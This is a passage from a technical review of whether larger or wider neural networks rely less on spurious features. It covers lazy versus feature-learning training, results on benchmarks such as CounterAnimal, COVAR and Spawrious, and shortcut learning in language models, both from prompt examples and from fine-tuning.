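With $a = 1/2$, each unit must change by 0.1 in a network of 100 units and by 0.01 in a network of 10,000. As the network gets wider, each unit changes less, and in the limit the network behaves like a linear model on the features it started with. Researchers call this lazy training. With $a = 1$, each unit must change by 1 at every width, so the network keeps learning features.

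Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, prove a general version of this result for deep fully connected networks. Their result covers different parametrizations, which are rules for how a network's weights, starting values and learning rate scale with its width $n$. If training is stable and changes the network's outputs, an infinitely wide network either learns features or trains lazily, but not both. The standard parametrization leads to lazy training, because the learning rate must shrink in proportion to $1/n$ to keep training stable.

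They propose a different scaling, the maximal update parametrization ($\mu$P), under which even infinitely wide networks learn features. In their tests on word meanings, the lazy limit produced essentially random word vectors, while under $\mu$P the vectors for American cities and states separated more clearly as width increased. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) similarly reports that, in small fully connected networks, the standard parametrization keeps features close to their starting values as width grows.

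*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the claim that lazy networks learn no features, though the disagreement is partly about what counts as a feature. It argues that tiny changes in very many units can add up to a large effect on the output, and proposes a way to recover features from them.

Yang and Hu stress that finite-width networks do learn features under the standard parametrization, so the theory doesn't imply that ordinary networks are lazy. Their theorem also assumes random starting weights. A pretrained network that trains lazily keeps its pretrained features, which may be almost all it needs on Waterbirds. The clearest case of width without feature learning is the 2020 Waterbirds experiment by Sagawa and colleagues, who froze the ResNet-18 and enlarged the model only by adding random combinations of the ResNet-18's outputs.

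### Lazy training under spurious correlation

George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022), in *Lazy vs hasty*, tested lazy training on CelebA and Waterbirds. They didn't vary width. Instead, they made a ResNet-18 more or less lazy by multiplying the change in its output since the start of training by a factor $\alpha$:

$$f^{\alpha}(x) = f_{\text{start}}(x) + \alpha\big(f(x)-f_{\text{start}}(x)\big)$$

They also divided the learning rate by $\alpha^2$. With $\alpha = 100$, a tiny change in the weights has a large effect on the output, so the features barely change. They tried $\alpha = 0.5$ as well, which makes the features change more than in ordinary training, where $\alpha = 1$. The Waterbirds networks started from ImageNet weights.

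Early in training, the lazy networks relied less on the spurious feature. When George and colleagues compared lazy and ordinary networks that did equally well on examples where the correlation held, the lazy ones did better on examples where it failed. These differences largely disappeared later in training, and on Waterbirds the ordinary networks ended slightly ahead.

A simple mathematical model in the same paper suggests why the early advantage might fade. In lazy training, how fast the model learns a pattern depends on how much the inputs vary along it, but not on the labels. In ordinary training, the speed also depends on how strongly the pattern is related to the labels, which favours a feature that fits most examples. Both kinds of training reach the same solution in this model, so only the order of learning differs.

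The experiment is limited as evidence about size because it measured the accuracy of complete networks, not how well the core feature could be decoded, so it can't show whether lazy networks had worse features. The description of the data also contains an error, since it mentions 180 images from each group of the Waterbirds training set, which has only 56 images of waterbirds on land.

Lazy networks can also prefer shortcuts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* analyses linear networks trained on clusters of examples and finds that they learn the directions of large clusters first. In a trained network, if the cluster centres are perpendicular and at distance 1 from the origin, the weight on cluster $k$'s direction has magnitude

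$$|w_k| = \frac{\pi_k}{\bar\sigma^2+\pi_k}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data and $\bar\sigma^2$ the average variance within clusters. For clusters with shares of 45 and 5 percent and a variance of 0.5, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09. With a variance of 0.001, they are 0.998 and 0.98, so the size of a cluster matters mainly when its examples are spread out. The formula describes the best linear fit to the data, so the preference for large clusters doesn't depend on lazy training.

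*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) reports a preference for simple features in both regimes. The predictions of a network trained on Waterbirds in the feature-learning regime depended almost entirely on three directions of its input. Scrambling everything else lowered accuracy only from 91.9 to 91.5 percent, while scrambling those three directions lowered it to 62.5 percent.

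Adding layers can increase reliance on a shortcut. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, trained fully connected networks on artificial data in which the core feature predicted the label 90 percent of the time and the shortcut 85 percent. They made the shortcut easier to extract by scaling it up to 64 times the size of the core feature. Deeper networks relied on the shortcut more, relative to the best possible classifier. The researchers also tested several widths but drew no conclusion about width. The networks started from random weights, so they had no pretrained features to offset the effect of depth.

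## Evidence from newer benchmarks and from language models

Most of the results so far come from Waterbirds and CelebA. In these datasets, a pretrained network can often recognize the core feature before it trains on the dataset, and researchers know the one spurious feature in advance. Newer image benchmarks relax one or both of these conditions. Language models can also pick up a shortcut from a few examples in a prompt, as well as from training.

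### Animals on common and uncommon backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced a test called CounterAnimal in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected photographs of 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled the backgrounds by hand. For each animal, they kept one background on which a particular CLIP model did well and one on which its accuracy was more than 5 percentage points lower. That model recognized 97.6 percent of polar bears on snow but only 70.9 percent on grass. The test has 7,174 photographs with common backgrounds and 5,926 with uncommon ones.

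The models do not train on these pictures. A CLIP model compares each photograph with 1,000 captions, one for each ImageNet class, and picks the closest match. Each caption is a phrase such as "A photo of" followed by the class name. Any spurious correlation must therefore come from the pretraining data, whereas on Waterbirds it comes from the fine-tuning data.

Five of the vision transformers were trained on the same collection of captioned images, LAION-2B, so comparing them isolates the effect of size fairly well. The number after the slash in each model's name is the patch size in pixels.

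| Network | Common background | Uncommon background | Drop in points | Difference in probits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 | 0.54 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 | 0.50 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 | 0.45 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 | 0.50 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 | 0.42 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that larger CLIP models are more robust. The drop in accuracy almost halves from the smallest network to the largest, but drops tend to shrink anyway as accuracy approaches 100 percent. The last column corrects for this by comparing the two accuracies on the probit scale, where the gap narrows unevenly and by less than a quarter.

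For the models that OpenAI trained on its own data, the two measures move in opposite directions as size increases. The drop shrank from 16.5 points for ViT-B/16 to 15.1 for ViT-L/14, while the difference in probits grew from 0.45 to 0.52. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness, which compares each model with a fitted line. Even so, much of the benefit of size here looks like a general gain in accuracy.

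Pretraining data mattered at least as much as model size. ViT-L/14 had a drop of 17.6 points when pretrained on LAION-400M and 16.0 points when pretrained on the much larger LAION-2B. With DataComp-1B, a more carefully filtered collection, the drop was 9.4 points, slightly smaller than the drop for the far larger ViT-bigG/14 pretrained on LAION-2B.

In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on images in which 80 percent of each class had the same background colour. Fine-tuning with CLIP's own caption-matching objective had no clear advantage over ordinary supervised training, even when the captions named the background colour.

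They also tested networks trained on ImageNet labels. The drop shrank with depth in the ResNets, from 18.3 points for ResNet-18 to 15.4 for ResNet-50 and 13.6 for ResNet-101. Size mattered less among the newer networks. ConvNeXt Small, Base and Large had drops of 8.3, 8.1 and 7.7 points, while ViT-L/16 had a larger drop (11.1) than ViT-B/16 (10.0). The two convolutional families, ResNet and ConvNeXt, differ more from each other than ConvNeXt differs from the transformers, much as in the equally tuned comparison on Waterbirds.

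Wang and colleagues also find the ImageNet networks more robust than CLIP models on this test. That comparison is doubtful because they chose photographs with backgrounds that hurt one CLIP model. A network that makes different mistakes from that model will tend to show a smaller drop even if it relies on backgrounds just as much. When comparing model sizes, they tried to limit this problem by leaving out models with the same architecture or pretraining data as that CLIP model.

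### How much of the drop comes from the background

CounterAnimal compares different photographs, so the animals may differ in pose, distance or visibility as well as background. *Concept Regions Matter* investigates whether the background is responsible for a mistake by hiding clusters of similar patches and measuring how much the match between image and caption falls. It counts the mistake as a background error if the patches that influence the match lie mainly outside the object.

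By this method, background errors were 6.2 percent of a CLIP ViT-B/16's mistakes on the common backgrounds and 7.3 percent on the uncommon ones. The network misclassified 32.1 percent of the photographs with common backgrounds and 46.6 percent of those with uncommon ones, so background errors affected about 2.0 and 3.4 percent of the photographs in each group. They account for only 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate between the groups. Most mistakes were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

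The method probably undercounts the effect of the background. When two species look alike, a small contribution from the grass or trees can determine which one the model predicts, even if the animal's own patches have more influence. But backgrounds may not explain the whole gap. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), the gaps for two of the stronger CLIP models stayed at about 10 and 6 points whether or not a masking method isolated the animal from its surroundings.

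*Concept Regions Matter* therefore introduces a more controlled test, COVAR. An image-editing model placed objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 kinds of background, which gave 33,000 images. Multiplying each network's error rate by its share of background errors gives the percentage of all images on which it made such an error:

| Pretraining data | Network | Accuracy | Background errors, share of mistakes | Background errors, share of all images |
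|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | ViT-L/14 | 59.7% | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| LAION-2B | ViT-H/14 | 60.2% | 16.4% | 6.5% |
| LAION-2B | ViT-bigG/14 | 61.6% | 17.8% | 6.8% |
| DataComp-1B | ViT-B/16 | 55.7% | 14.2% | 6.3% |
| DataComp-1B | ViT-L/14 | 62.2% | 15.7% | 5.9% |
| OpenAI | ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| OpenAI | ViT-L/14 | 56.5% | 17.1% | 7.4% |

Within each pretraining set, larger models made fewer errors overall but about as many background errors. This evidence against a special benefit of size is stronger than the evidence for one from the CounterAnimal drops, but it depends on the patch-hiding method and on edited images that may contain artefacts.

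The differences between pretraining sets are also small for the ViT-L/14 models, at most 1.5 points. Smaller patches did not always help, although the paper claims that they consistently do. With DataComp-1B, background errors fell from 23.6 percent of mistakes for ViT-B/32 to 14.2 percent for ViT-B/16, which has smaller patches, but with OpenAI's data they rose from 14.0 to 15.6 percent.

Shrinking the object had a much larger effect, raising ViT-bigG/14's share of background errors from 17.8 to 32.7 percent. *Corner Cases* (2025) finds that ImageNet pictures tend to show large, centred objects, and that background cues tend to be stronger when the object is small or off-centre. Average accuracy on pictures like ImageNet's can therefore hide a weakness with distant objects.

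*From What to How* (2025) also reports that larger CLIP models were better at telling pictures of a class from pictures that contain only its spurious features. But they were better at telling the class from unrelated classes too, which again suggests a general improvement. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) used a similar test on ImageNet networks, with real photographs that show a spurious feature without the object. Spurious features strongly influenced every network trained only on ImageNet-1k, and the paper attributes this more to the training set than to the choice of classifier.

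### Dog breeds on swapped backgrounds

In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) tested fine-tuned networks on a harder problem than Waterbirds. They used an image generator to make about 152,000 realistic pictures of four dog breeds in six settings, such as jungle and snow. All breeds are equally common in training, so class balancing can't help.

In the one-to-one tasks, each dog breed has its own usual background in 87 or 97 percent of its training images, and all four breeds share another background in the rest. The test puts each breed on a background it never had in training. In the many-to-many tasks, two breeds appear in training only on one pair of backgrounds and the other two only on another pair, and the test swaps the pairs. During training, the background narrows the answer to two breeds, and the network must use the dog's appearance to choose between them. A network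 that combined the cues this way would do perfectly in training and get every test image wrong.

Each version has an easy, a medium and a hard dataset. The table gives test accuracy after ordinary training:

| Network | One-to-one, medium | Many-to-many, easy | Many-to-many, medium | Many-to-many, hard | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.9% | 72.5% | 51.4% | 47.0% | 63.1% |
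| ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 83.8% | 53.1% | 58.7% | 70.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.6% | 71.5% | 43.2% | 45.0% | 59.4% |

With ordinary training, ResNet-50 beat ResNet-18 on all six datasets, so larger pretrained models can help even when pretraining hasn't nearly solved the task. But the benefit depended on the training method. With one method that penalizes differences between the features of the training groups, average accuracy was 71.9 percent for ResNet-18 and 70.2 percent for ResNet-50.

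The transformer did worst even though it had the larger pretraining set, ImageNet-22k, which had put transformers ahead in the Waterbirds comparison by Ghosal and colleagues. The many-to-many tasks have no exceptions to learn from, but that can't be the whole reason, because the transformer was also behind on the one-to-one task in the table, which has exceptions.

The comparison includes only one transformer. Lynch and colleagues tuned its learning rate and weight decay for accuracy on data like the training data. Every method they compared scored 98 to 99 percent on such data, so this accuracy gave them little information for choosing a robust setting. Their best ResNet-50 result is 17.1 points above their best transformer result, but the ResNet result used a training method for which they report no transformer figures. With ordinary training for both, the gap is 10.7 points.

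Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* that the best training methods on one benchmark did poorly on another. They advise practitioners to rely on the benchmark most similar to their own problem. Rankings of architectures may not carry over between benchmarks either, since the results for transformers on Waterbirds and Spawrious conflict.

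### Several spurious features at once

Last-layer retraining and group reweighting correct only the spurious features that someone has labelled. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes how reducing reliance on one shortcut can increase reliance on another. Other researchers documented this side effect in 2023 and named it Whac-a-Mole.

Adding a second spurious feature to the earlier two-feature example shows how this can happen. Suppose each image also contains a boat or a fence, and that this object and the background each match the bird in 95 percent of the training images. Let $t$ be +1 for a boat and −1 for a fence. One training step from zero then gives the score $0.25c + 0.90s + 0.90t$. Balancing the data by background alone changes the score after that step to $0.25c + 0.90t$. The table shows the score multiplied by the label, which is positive when the prediction is right.

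| Image | Before balancing | After balancing the background |
|---|---|---|
| Both features match the bird | +2.05 | +1.15 |
| Only the background conflicts | +0.25 | +1.15 |
| Only the object conflicts | +0.25 | −0.65 (wrong) |
| Both conflict | −1.55 (wrong) | −0.65 (wrong) |

Balancing the background made the classifier fail on images it had previously classified correctly. If the two spurious features vary independently within each class, accuracy would still be 95 percent in each of the four groups defined by bird and background, so the usual worst-group accuracy would not reveal these failures.

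This matters for comparisons of size, because a larger network might encode more of the unlabelled spurious features along with the core feature. A high DFR WGA measured on one known spurious feature wouldn't rule this out. On UrbanCars, which has two known spurious features, size helped CLIP-like models much less when both features conflicted with the label than when both agreed with it. *MiMu* (2025), which proposes a training method for transformers, reports cases where the model relied less on a strong shortcut when a weak one was also present, and leaves open how such shortcuts interact.

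### Shortcuts in a prompt

A language model can learn a task from a few labelled examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) tested whether models pick up shortcuts in this way. In most of their experiments, the prompt had four examples, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative. They added a trigger (an ordinary word or the sentence "This is a shortcut.") to the examples with one label. They then added the same trigger to test reviews with the other label and measured how far accuracy fell.

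Their paper reports that larger models rely on shortcuts more. Most of the evidence comes from OPT, a family of models released in 2022. The table averages the published figures over four classification tasks with two triggers each, and over two extraction tasks, also with two triggers each:

| OPT model | Accuracy without the trigger, classification | Drop, classification | Accuracy with the trigger, classification | Drop, extraction |
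|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 84.1% | 19.2 | 64.9% | 9.2 |
| 2.7 billion | 82.7% | 18.2 | 64.6% | 8.5 |
| 6.7 billion | 86.8% | 19.5 | 67.3% | 4.4 |
| 13 billion | 90.0% | 25.9 | 64.1% | 5.5 |

In classification, accuracy dropped by almost the same amount in the three smaller models and by more in the largest, which also started from the highest accuracy. With the misleading trigger, all four models were about equally accurate, so the largest model lost its advantage but did not end up much worse than the others.

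In the extraction tasks, the models had to copy out a particular item, such as a film director's name. The prompt marked the director's name with a trigger, and the test put the same trigger around an actor's name. Tang and colleagues claim the same size trend for these tasks, but the two larger OPT models dropped less than the two smaller ones.

They also compared two sizes of GPT-2, an older family. With the trigger word, the average drop across three tasks was 1.0 point for the smaller model and 33.7 for the larger. But the smaller model was barely better than chance without the trigger, and a model that learns little from the examples will often not learn their shortcuts either.

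Learning from examples in the prompt could explain why larger size sometimes hurts performance here. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) argues from a theoretical model that small models concentrate on the most important features, while larger ones cover more features and are easier to distract. Huang and colleagues found that wider networks keep rare features during training, which helped them in that setting. In a prompt, covering more features could give a misleading one more influence.

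*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related result from 2023 on a task called hindsight neglect, in which a model must use a bet's expected value to judge whether the bet was worth taking. The examples in the prompt are correctly labeled but misleading, and in the test questions the bet's outcome disagrees with its expected value. Accuracy started near chance and fell below it as training computation approached about $10^{22}$ operations. Larger models apparently learned the wrong rule from the examples more effectively. These trends come from models available by early 2023 and may not hold for later ones.

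### Shortcuts learned in training

When a language model is fine-tuned, as BERT was for MultiNLI and CivilComments, the shortcut changes its weights. Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, studied this in models trained on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. They first searched eight datasets for shortcuts. They used a language model to generate simple rules, and counted a rule as a shortcut if it scored at least 20 points higher than both guessing and always giving the most common answer. They also checked whether surface features, such as the length of an answer, predicted which answer was correct. They found shortcuts in four of the eight datasets.

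They then trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on ExploreToM, which has shortcuts, and on OpenToM, where they had found none. Supervised fine-tuning taught the models to give the correct answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded them for reaching correct answers after writing out their reasoning.

| Dataset and training | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
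| ExploreToM, before training | 49.5% | 62.0% |
| ExploreToM, supervised fine-tuning | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| ExploreToM, reinforcement learning | 93.2% | 94.3% |
| OpenToM, before training | 40.6% | 46.4% |
| OpenToM, supervised fine-tuning | 77.4% | 83.1% |
| OpenToM, reinforcement learning | 83.0% | 89.1% |

The larger model's 12.5-point lead on ExploreToM almost disappeared after training, while its lead on OpenToM stayed at about 6 points. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a simple rule takes little capacity to learn, so extra capacity doesn't help.

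But the datasets also differ in ways other than their shortcuts, and scores near 95 percent leave little room for a larger model to do better. Adding an artificial shortcut to OpenToM and testing models on questions where that shortcut fails would distinguish between these explanations.

After training on ExploreToM, accuracy on another dataset, Hi-ToM, fell from 38.5 to about 32 percent for the smaller model and from 43.6 to between 34 and 35 percent for the larger. The larger model's lead shrank from 5.1 points to between 2 and 4. Hi-ToM is an imperfect test of reasoning, because a simple rule about where an object was when a person left the scene answers 95 percent of its questions. But the drop shows that what the models learned from ExploreToM transferred badly.

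Model size may affect shortcut use differently in prompting and in training. In a prompt, a larger model may be better at finding any pattern in four examples, including a wrong one. In training, even a small model gets enough examples to learn an easy shortcut, and a larger model's advantage depends on whether learning the core feature also improves performance on the training data. A direct comparison would give several sizes of one model family the same shortcut, once through the prompt and once through fine-tuning, and score both on the same examples where the shortcut fails.
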